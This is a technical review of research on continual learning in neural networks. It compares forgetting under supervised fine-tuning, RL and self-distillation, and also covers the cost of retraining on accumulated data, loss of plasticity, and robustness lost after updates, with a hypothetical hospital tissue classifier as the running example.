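Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This training is on-policy, meaning that the training text comes from the current version of the model.

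In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much models forget under the two approaches. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other two and on mathematics and safety. A larger model generated the answers used for SFT. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

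| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

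SFT learned instruction following better, but GRPO forgot far less than SFT in every case. To find out why, the researchers removed parts of GRPO. Dropping its usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama was trained on instructions. An older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less than GRPO but forgot little. The source of the answers mattered most. SFT caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers that the original model had written before training, but little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

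Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor* based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all answers y of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)). Suppose the original model gives three possible answers to a prompt with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and only the first two are correct. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the first two in the same proportion, at 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence from the original is 0.69. SFT on a dataset containing only the second answer would push that answer's probability to 1, a divergence of 2.30. Both models are always correct, but the second has changed much more. They prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges on the closest correct distribution.

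To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The divergence between the original and updated models on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71 per cent in language models. The proof concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, which explained 93 per cent in the small network. Changes in weights, scaled by their Fisher importance as in EWC, explained only 58 per cent there.

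When the researchers chose SFT labels that kept the network as close as possible to the original, it forgot less than it did with RL. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from ending training close to the original network, which other methods could in principle also do. However, *Retaining by Doing* found that the link between divergence from the original network and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments.

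This explanation also suggests that RL's advantage is limited to tasks with many acceptable answers, where SFT may push the model towards an unusual one. For the tissue classifier, each image has one correct label, so both methods train the model towards the same answer, and there is less reason to expect on-policy training to help.

### Self-distillation

RL needs a way to score answers, and often only example answers are available. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this case. The same model plays two roles. The teacher sees a question x together with an example answer c, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its word probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimising

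L = KL(student's distribution given x ‖ teacher's distribution given x and c).

In practice, the opposite direction of the divergence worked better. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. (The name can cause confusion, because, as *iSDFT* (2026) points out, an earlier method also called SDFT generates its training answers only once, before training starts.)

SDFT depends on a teacher that is accurate but still similar to the original model. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters solved 42 per cent of problems alone and all of them when shown an example answer. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. When models learned three skills in sequence (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning), the one trained with SDFT kept earlier skills while learning new ones, whereas the one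 trained with SFT lost each skill after moving to the next.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After SDFT, the model answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98 per cent with SDFT and 80 per cent with SFT. They call the indirect questions out-of-distribution, but these questions concern facts the model had just studied, so they are closer to a test of understanding than to a test on data from a new hospital.

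SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

Evidence is mixed on a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher is given feedback or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on coding problems. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on a longer sequence of mathematics, science, tool use and coding. Right after the mathematics stage, SDPO scored 56.42 per cent on mathematics and GRPO scored 44.67. By the end of the sequence, SDPO had fallen to 34.38 per cent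 on mathematics and to 9.93 per cent on tool use, where the original model scored 48.90. A version whose teacher changed faster fell to almost zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

GRPO and SDPO both train on the model's own answers, so on-policy data cannot fully explain low forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* suggests that the training target also matters. GRPO rewards a complete answer for being correct, while SDPO pushes every word towards the teacher's choice, so it also trains the model on habits of style and formatting that do not affect correctness. These extra changes can build up over several tasks.

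Models trained on one subject with SDPO mostly improved on tests very similar to that subject or very different from it, and lost most on those in between. Mathematics training lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 62.94 to 58.72 per cent, and averaging the weights from before and after that training brought it back to 62.25 per cent. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a model retrained on data from the latest hospital could lose more accuracy at a new hospital that partly resembles that one than at a completely different one.

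### Recasting new examples

Liu and colleagues, whose sequence of mathematics subjects appeared in the previous section, change the new examples instead of restricting the update. Their method, Skill Schema Transport, has four steps:

1. The model from before the update turns each worked solution into a general procedure, such as "isolate the variable, solve, check the result".
2. The system finds the most similar procedure in a stored library, and adds a new one if nothing is close enough.
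3. It adds the matching procedure to the question, and the model trains on the original answer.
4. At test time, the model gets only the question.

The idea is that a model should change less if it can treat unfamiliar problems as cases of something it already knows how to do. For the Qwen model, forgetting fell from 42.41 to 7.10 points. Its final average over the four subjects was 25.12 per cent, compared with 26.25 before any of this training and 19.96 after ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The method prevented most of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning but did not make the model better at mathematics. The Llama model started at only 8.69 per cent and reached 20.30 with ordinary training and 22.83 with the new method.

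The paper also reports an average over five general tests that were not part of the sequence. Qwen scored 74.84 per cent before training, 58.92 after sequential fine-tuning and 72.06 with the new method. This result mostly measures retention, because the original model could already do these tests, although the paper calls it out-of-distribution generalisation. There was little forgetting when both models learned three interactive tasks through RL. The average drop was 1.47 points even without the new method, which is consistent with the other evidence on RL.

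### Updating the weights or the prompt

Developers can also adapt a language model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of both kinds on the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main task sequence has three unrelated tasks: choosing software tools (ToolUse), answering numerical questions about company finances (FinQA) and answering biology questions (SciKE-Bio). Each task has 500 training examples, and the test sets contain 50, 128 and 68 questions. Each task also requires its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero.

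Two methods keep the model's weights frozen and change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best versions, while ACE edits a written playbook. GEPA improved FinQA performance by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE showed a similar but slightly milder pattern. Frozen weights therefore do not prevent forgetting if later training can overwrite the instructions. Developers could save the finance prompt and restore it for finance questions, but they would have to identify those questions first, as they would with separate weights.

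SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. The comparison uses a modified version in which the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage, so it is closely related to learning without forgetting. SDPO finished above its starting scores in finance and biology. This doesn't contradict the poor results in *Denser ≠ Better*, because SDPO here means training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of matching a teacher word by word. Cartridges and In-place TTT, which store new material in compressed form, were less sensitive to changes of task than the prompt methods but made no steady progress. With only 50 tool-use questions, each answer changes the score by two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

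Strong retention can be a disadvantage when facts change. The researchers also trained the model on Wikipedia facts that had changed between monthly snapshots, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. SDFT learned almost none of the changed facts, even after the researchers removed formatting edits and gave credit for partly correct answers. Those corrections did eliminate an apparent loss on unchanged facts, where SDFT's score had fallen from about 0.30 to 0.15. On the last set of changes, GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22, and SDPO had started at 0.17.

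In one experiment, the model reads companies' annual reports and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trains on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and is tested on both past years and future years it has not yet trained on. The prompt methods and GRPO got worse on future years, while SDFT's accuracy on them rose from near 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. However, by the end of the sequence 2020 is the only future year left, and it has 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6 per cent of the time.

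## Retraining on all the data collected so far

The methods in the previous section are meant to make up for missing data. If the operators of the tissue classifier still have every image, they can train it on all the images together, which is called joint training. Continual learning researchers usually treat the accuracy of joint training as the upper bound and judge other methods by how close they come to it.

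### What the ceiling assumes

Joint training minimises average error over the whole archive, so its accuracy is a sensible upper bound for the hospitals in the archive. This bound is only a convention, because training can end at a poor solution, and a few of the results below exceed it. The bound doesn't apply to hospital six, because the training objective doesn't include that hospital's data.

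Joint training also assumes that the operators may keep the images, that the old labels are still correct, and that someone can pay for the computation. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) includes a sequence of four periods in which the labels go out of date. The images are clean in the first period, rotated in the second, and both rotated and noisy in the third. The fourth period has the same kind of images as the third, but every class has a new label. The third period has 6,000 images and the fourth has 4,000, so a model trained on all the data gets more outdated labels than current ones for the kind of image it now has to classify.

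Ji and colleagues found that pooling the historical data and then fine-tuning on the final period often worked well across their sequences. Methods that used the order of the periods did no better. Ji and colleagues tested on the final period, which had also supplied training images, so their results measure performance on current data.

### The cost of starting again

Suppose one hospital joins each year for ten years with a batch of images, all batches are the same size, and every training run makes the same number of passes through its data. Retraining from scratch each year processes one batch in the first year, two in the second and so on, for a total of T(T + 1)/2 batches after T years.

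| Policy | Batches in year t | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 10 |
| Replay, a quarter old data | 1.33 | about 13 |
| Replay, half old data | 2 | 20 |
| All data, from scratch | t | 55 |

The exact total for half-and-half replay is 19, because the first year has nothing to replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same ratios for the computation needed per new token, or word piece. It also found that, for large models, using extra computation to increase model size helped more than using it to raise the share of old data from 25 to 50 per cent.

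Retraining from scratch takes much more compute when updates are frequent. If the same images arrived monthly, it would process the equivalent of 605 yearly batches, while half-and-half replay would stay at about 20. Most of the compute for retraining would go into models that the operators soon discard. The final run from scratch processes only ten yearly batches, as much as ten years of training on new data alone.

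### Warm starts

An obvious way to save computation is to start from last year's model, which already fits most of the images, and train it on the whole archive. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested whether this warm start lowers accuracy. They split the CIFAR-10 training photographs at random into two halves, trained an 18-layer network on one half, and then continued training it on both. They trained a second network on both halves from random weights. The two networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one scored 74.4 per cent on held-back images and the other scored 78.0 per cent. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 35.0 and 41.4 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the two networks scored almost the same.

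Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because the second round of training included all the old images. Distribution shift cannot explain it either, because both halves of the data came from the same distribution. Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but with those settings the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one. It had more or less retrained from scratch, since its final weights had little in common with the ones it started from.

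The damage seems to come from an imbalance. The network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce large ones. Ash and Adams propose a remedy called shrink and perturb, which changes each weight w before a new round of training:

w ← λw + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

In a simple network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying the weights by λ multiplies the outputs by λ to the power L. The class with the highest output stays the same, but the network becomes less confident, so the old images produce larger gradients again. If a three-layer network's outputs for two classes differ by 10 in favour of the correct class, that class has a probability of 99.995 per cent. Shrinking the weights with λ = 0.6 reduces the difference to 2.16 and the probability to about 90 per cent. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, an 18-layer network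 with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and trained much faster.

Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and no learning-rate schedule, although both are standard. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that augmentation recovered much of the lost accuracy, but fresh networks trained with augmentation still did better. Adding weight penalties and the shrink-and-perturb method narrowed the gap further. In *TIC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a modern training recipe on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network that had all the data from the start reached 80.9 per cent accuracy. Networks that received the data in two, four and eight instalments, with the same total amount of training, reached 80.8, 80.6 and 80.0 per cent. With a good recipe, warm starts therefore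 reduce accuracy only slightly over a handful of updates.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that is updated many times can become steadily worse at learning new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) turned ImageNet into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two classes by making 250 passes through 1,200 training images. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about what a linear model achieves. The tasks came in random order, so the later ones were no harder on average.

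*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested cumulative retraining on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network started with five classes and gained five more at a time, and at each step it was trained further on all the data so far. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower, despite data augmentation, weight penalties and a learning-rate schedule. Keeping all the old data therefore protects against forgetting but not against this relative loss of accuracy.

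Continual backpropagation counters loss of plasticity by replacing a few little-used units during training. A unit's usefulness is a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The algorithm gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's predictions barely change. In a layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. On CIFAR-100, this eliminated the loss of plasticity, while shrink and perturb only reduced it.

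Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect but don't agree on its cause. *SingularClip* (2026) describes dormant units, which respond to almost no inputs. They receive almost no gradient, so they stay dormant, and the network loses capacity. Another explanation is that weights grow during training. In many modern networks, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each update has less effect. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, also mention optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier tasks.

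Dormant units are the best-known warning sign, but not a very reliable one. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), the share of dead units had a correlation of −0.51 with final accuracy, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. In one experiment in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), 62 per cent of units were dormant after training with ReDO, a method that resets dormant units, compared with 50 per cent after ordinary training.

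Larger models lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. Training on the eight languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but every model eventually learned it more slowly. The two smallest models began to slow after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh.

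They estimate that the decline starts after 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is well outside the range they tested. The effects they measured were also mostly small.

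They also trained three of their smaller models, with up to 27 million parameters, on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too. The largest fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time. Long training can therefore reduce plasticity even when the mix of data stays the same.

Sudden changes make loss of plasticity worse. Liu and Mou trained a network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then a new set of random labels, and so on. After 50 sets, its training accuracy had fallen from 100 per cent to the level of guessing. When each set of labels blended into the next in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Cumulative retraining similarly makes changes gradual, since the tenth hospital supplies only a tenth of the archive. But the network in the CIFAR-100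 experiment lost plasticity even though each addition made up a smaller share of its data than the last.

### TiC-CLIP

Garg and colleagues also tested cumulative retraining on real changes over time. They used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images without labelled examples of the classes. Their main collection has 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from the web, dated from 2014 to 2022 by when each first appeared in a web crawl. The data arrived in seven yearly steps, with the earliest years merged. Two smaller collections, of 15 million pairs from Flickr and 12 million from Reddit, arrived in four steps each. (TiC-LM, a later benchmark, applies the same idea to language models.)

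At each step, the cumulative method continued from the latest model and trained on all the data so far, with a fixed budget C. The reference method started from scratch at each step t, with a budget of tC. Over T steps, the totals are TC and T(T + 1)/2 × C, so the reference method uses (T + 1)/2 times as much computation, which is 2.5 times as much over four steps and 4 times as much over seven. Both methods use TC to produce the final model, and the difference arises because the reference method starts again every year. The headline 2.5-fold reduction therefore follows from the design, and the experiment measured how much accuracy the cumulative method loses in exchange.

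The table gives results for a version of the web collection that had about a billion pairs before filtering. The year-by-year tests measure how often the model matches an image with its caption. Equal-share replay trains on the new data plus the same amount of old data, split evenly among past years.

| Method | Relative compute | Past years | Current year | Future years | ImageNet | Altered ImageNet |
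|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 52.6% | 58.4% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Equal-share replay | 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 40.3% |
| All data, from latest model | 1 | 62.1% | 57.3% | 41.2% | 48.9% | 41.3% |
| The same, more compute | 1.5 | 63.0% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 53.0% | 44.3% |
| All data, from scratch | 4 | 64.3% | 58.6% | 41.8% | 53.6% | 44.0% |

Continuing to train the latest model gave scores within about two points of retraining from scratch on the year-by-year tests. It trailed by 4.7 points on ImageNet, but extra computation closed most of that gap, and retraining from scratch still used 2.7 times as much computation. Retraining from scratch is competitive only when it gets that full amount. When Garg and colleagues limited computation to C and started from random weights each time, the model trained on the Flickr collection scored 5.2 per cent on ImageNet,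 compared with 29.3 per cent for the one that continued from the latest model.

Only some of these tests are out-of-distribution. Past and current years are in-distribution for a model that trains on the whole archive. Future years are new to it, and the methods hardly differ on them. Keeping the old data raised accuracy on future years by less than one point, compared with about ten points on past years. ImageNet and its altered versions, which include sketches and artistic renderings, also come from outside the training collection, although a web crawl will contain plenty of sketches. Keeping the old data helped on these too, but accuracy rose more on ordinary ImageNet than on the altered versions, so the gain looks like general improvement rather than greater robustness to shift.

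Accumulating data helped more on the smaller collections. Keeping all the old data raised accuracy on future years from 23.7 to 27.6 per cent on Flickr, and from 27.5 to 33.4 per cent on Reddit. This may be because one year of data from either collection is too little to train a good model, while one year of the web collection is enough. When the researchers gave the Flickr models less than half the computation, the benefit fell to 1.6 points. The tissue classifier also has small yearly batches, so it is probably closer to the Flickr and Reddit cases.

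Standard robustness tests can also miss changes over time. OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, did about 8 per cent worse on web images from 2021 and 2022 than models trained on more recent data. The gap was widest for captions that mentioned COVID-19, which the OpenAI models could not have learned about from their older data. Yet these models were slightly more robust than the newer ones on the altered versions of ImageNet.

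### When computation is the limit

Much of continual-learning research limits how much old data a method may store but not how much computation it may use. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue that many companies can easily store old data but have limited computation. They estimate that storing CLEAR, a collection of dated photographs, costs at most 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100.

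They therefore let every method keep all the data but limited how much it could train at each step. In one test, a network started with 1.2 million stored images and received another 60,000 at each of 20 steps. It could process 600,000 images per step, between a quarter and half of those stored. The baseline continued training the latest model on images drawn at random from everything stored. At step five, only about 24,000 of the 600,000 images would be new. Even so, no rule for choosing images, distillation penalty or correction to the final layer beat the baseline, and its lead grew as the budget shrank. Distillation, for example, has to run the old model as well as the new one, which leaves less of the budget for training.

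The baseline used by Prabhu and colleagues is a form of replay with a very large buffer, so their results do not show that retraining from scratch is best. TiC-CLIP found that, on its smallest web subset, EWC used about 20 per cent more compute than training on new data alone and did slightly worse, even on past years. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that when storage is plentiful, simple replay works well, but restoring lost plasticity matters as much as preventing forgetting.

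The expense of retraining a large model is a reason to continue from the latest version instead of starting over, but it doesn't justify leaving out old data. Garg and colleagues cite a CLIP model that took 240,000 processor-hours to train, about a month on 400 processors. At the $3 an hour that Prabhu and colleagues quote, one run would cost $720,000. Developers who adapt somebody else's language model have a stronger case for training without old data, because they usually cannot get the model's original training data.

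For the hospitals, privacy is a stronger argument than cost against retraining on all the data. A tissue classifier takes little compute to retrain and storage is cheap, but a hospital may not be allowed to share its images or may have to delete them after a few years. Garg and colleagues tested smaller buffers partly because data-expiry policies may forbid keeping everything. In their tests, equal-share replay came within about two points of replaying the whole archive at the same budget, while using 3.5 times less old data at the last step.

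Continual learning can also make it harder to delete data. If a patient has an image removed from the archive, a model that continues from last year's weights was still trained on that image, and a model that copies last year's predictions was trained on it indirectly. Retraining from scratch on the remaining images removes the deleted image's influence but requires a full training run.

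## Keeping accuracy on old tasks while losing robustness on them

After updates, the tissue classifier could be as accurate as before on hospital one's ordinary images but less accurate on images with a darker stain. The premise of retained robustness would then be false. OOD forgetting is this later loss of accuracy on shifted versions of a task when ordinary accuracy is intact. To detect it, the operators would need a second accuracy matrix with the same rows and columns but shifted test images.

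If the premise holds, the two matrices should tell much the same story. In the most direct test so far, they did not.

### The Pi0 experiment

Ruiz and colleagues tested the premise on Pi0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Pi0 had already been trained on large collections of images, text and robot recordings.

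The study follows up *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which found that such models forget very little if training replays some old examples. On one set of ten tasks, Pi0's forgetting score was 0.70 with plain sequential fine-tuning, 0.61 with EWC and about zero with replay.

Ruiz and colleagues repeated this set-up on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up a bowl from different places. In Object, it puts different groceries in a basket, and in Goal it does different things in the same scene. LIBERO-10 varies all of these. Pi0 learned the tasks in each suite in sequence. The researchers stored 1,000 frames from each finished task, about a fifth of its data, and filled every later training batch with equal parts new and stored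 frames.

After each task, they tested the model on every task it had learned so far, in ordinary scenes and in altered scenes from a second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. The altered scenes vary in background, lighting, camera angle, the robot's starting position, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, and sensor noise. The model never trained on these scenes.

Their measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer (NBT). If R(k, i) is the success rate on task i after training on task k, and N is the number of tasks, then

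NBT(i) = average of R(i, i) − R(k, i) over all later tasks k,

NBT = (1/N) × Σ NBT(i), where the last task counts as zero.

A positive NBT means forgetting. In the invented matrix for three hospitals, accuracy on hospital one went from 90 to 92 and then to 80 per cent, an average drop of 4 points from its initial value. Accuracy on hospital two fell by 6 points and hospital three counts as zero, so the average across the three, the NBT, is 3.3 points. The same matrix has a forgetting score of 9, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

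| Suite | Success when learned, ordinary scenes | Success when learned, altered scenes | NBT, ordinary scenes | NBT, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

Pi0 lost almost none of its performance on old tasks in ordinary scenes, and in three suites it improved slightly. But its success on an old task often fell to about zero in altered scenes after it was trained on one or two more tasks.

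Some of the gap between ordinary and altered scenes existed before any forgetting could occur. Right after Pi0 learned a task, before it trained on anything else, its success was already 0.25 to 0.38 lower in altered scenes. Different lighting did little harm, but a different starting position for the robot cut success in the Object suite from 0.91 to 0.21. NBT excludes this initial drop because it measures only what the model lost afterwards.

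### Why a low starting score hides forgetting

If a task's success rate starts low, it can't drop much, because it can't fall below zero. LIBERO-10 has the smallest OOD forgetting score in the table, but its success rate in altered scenes started at only 0.18.

If success on every task fell to zero as soon as the model learned the next one, NBT would be about nine-tenths of the average starting success rate, because the last of the ten tasks counts as zero. (This assumes that the last task started at about the average.) The highest possible NBT would therefore be roughly 0.47 for Spatial, 0.58 for Object, 0.42 for Goal and 0.16 for LIBERO-10. By this calculation, Pi0 lost about 85 per cent of its initial success in altered scenes on Spatial and Object, and practically all of it on Goal and LIBERO-10, even though LIBERO-10 had the lowest NBT.

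Ordinary forgetting scores have the same flaw. Liu, Kim and colleagues trained Pi0 without pretraining, and its average NBT was −0.04, which looks like perfect retention. But its average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.86 for the fully pretrained version. When they stored only ten frames per task, all the models forgot nearly everything, and the forgetting scores mostly reflected how well each model had initially learned the tasks.

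### What changed inside the model

Ruiz and colleagues also looked for the cause in Pi0's representations, the numbers that its layers compute from an input. They fed the same recorded frames to two versions of the model, one from just after it learned a task and one from the end of training, and compared the representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

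In the part of the model that processes images, the representations of altered scenes drifted only slightly more than those of ordinary scenes, by at most 0.02. The difference was small but consistent in the layers that combine images with language, and largest and most variable in the layers that produce movements. This suggests that the damage lies mainly after the visual stage. However, some of the difference in drift could come from the recordings, because those of ordinary scenes came from the final model, while those of altered scenes came from the model just after it learned each task, since the final model mostly failed there.

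The researchers then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's representations to predict a quantity, such as the position of the object the robot had to move. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average position, and negative for anything worse. Probes fitted on ordinary scenes did poorly on altered ones, with a median R² for the object's position of −1.32 in the image-and-language layers and −3.33 in the movement layers. Probes fitted on altered scenes usually did much better on those scenes. The representations of altered scenes therefore still contained the object's position, but in a different form than in ordinary scenes.

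This mismatch is a plausible explanation for the failures, because the movement layers may depend on the information being in its old form. But the probes do not prove it, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a mismatch can accompany a failure without causing it. A stronger test would realign the representations and check whether the robot succeeded again.

There is also some evidence of a common cause. On Spatial and Object, Pi0 still succeeded on a few old tasks at certain points in training, and these tasks and points were largely the same whatever the researchers had changed in the scene. The patterns of success under different kinds of change had an average correlation of 0.73 for Spatial and 0.82 for Object. If Pi0 had simply become bad at handling new camera angles, for example, the pattern for camera angles should have differed from the others.

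Lost performance may also be easier to restore than it looks. Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained Pi0 on tasks it had forgotten, all in ordinary scenes. It regained its peak success in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps, while a small model without pretraining needed 33 to 187 per cent. Repeating the experiment in altered scenes would show whether robustness also returns quickly.

All the OOD results come from one model, one replay scheme and one training run per suite. They show that replay can preserve ordinary accuracy without preserving robustness. The study did not test a model trained on all ten tasks together, so it does not show whether cumulative retraining would do better. Even the good result in ordinary scenes may be optimistic. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports more forgetting on real robot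 data than earlier work had found in simulation.

### Fine-tuning broadly pretrained image models

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested whether models with very broad pretraining stay robust after fine-tuning. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight collections of unusual images of ImageNet's classes, including sketches, cartoons, photographs from odd viewpoints and artificially corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on one collection and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. They repeated this for each collection and averaged the changes.

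The table gives results for four models with the same architecture, all of which had also trained on ordinary ImageNet before the test. The accuracies are averages over the eight collections, calculated from the published figures.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | Change | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
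| OpenAI's collection, 400 million images | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two models that started out most robust ended up least robust. How much robustness they lost depends heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser and a low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points, although it and the OpenAI model were still the least robust of the group. Models of this kind also lost more accuracy when they trained on fewer images, which could be a problem for the hospitals, whose yearly batches may be small.

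These losses are only partly OOD forgetting, because ordinary accuracy fell too. Fine-tuning the LAION-2B model on ImageNet's validation photographs reduced its accuracy on artistic renditions from 68.8 to 36.3 per cent, but it also reduced accuracy on a close copy of the ordinary ImageNet test from 75.6 to 59.4 per cent. An ordinary test would therefore have shown some sign of the problem, whereas with Pi0 it showed none.

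### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offered an earlier explanation for losses like these in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with training only the final layer, or head. Researchers also call this second method linear probing, though here it is used to adapt the model rather than to inspect it. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85 per cent accuracy on ID data, compared with 83 per cent for training only the head, but 59 per cent on OOD data, compared with 66 per cent.

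They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's features only in the directions that the training data cover. A small model learning the rule x1 − x2 shows how this does harm. It predicts v × (b1·x1 + b2·x2), where v is the head. The pretrained features are already perfect, with b1 = 1 and b2 = −1, and v starts at zero. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

If only the head is trained, v rises to 1, and the model correctly answers −1 for the unseen input (0, 1). In full fine-tuning, v and b1 rise together until their product is 1, while b2 stays at −1 because x2 is zero in the training example. With very small training steps, b1² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b1 = 1.27. The model still answers the training example correctly, but it answers −0.79 for the unseen input because b1 grew and b2 did not.

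To avoid this problem, Kumar and colleagues train the head first and then the whole model. In the example, the error is zero after the first stage, so the second stage doesn't change the features. On their ten datasets, this raised OOD accuracy by 10 points and ID accuracy by 1 point over ordinary fine-tuning. They expected the problem only where the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With weaker features, or test data close to the training data, full fine-tuning could do better than training the head alone.

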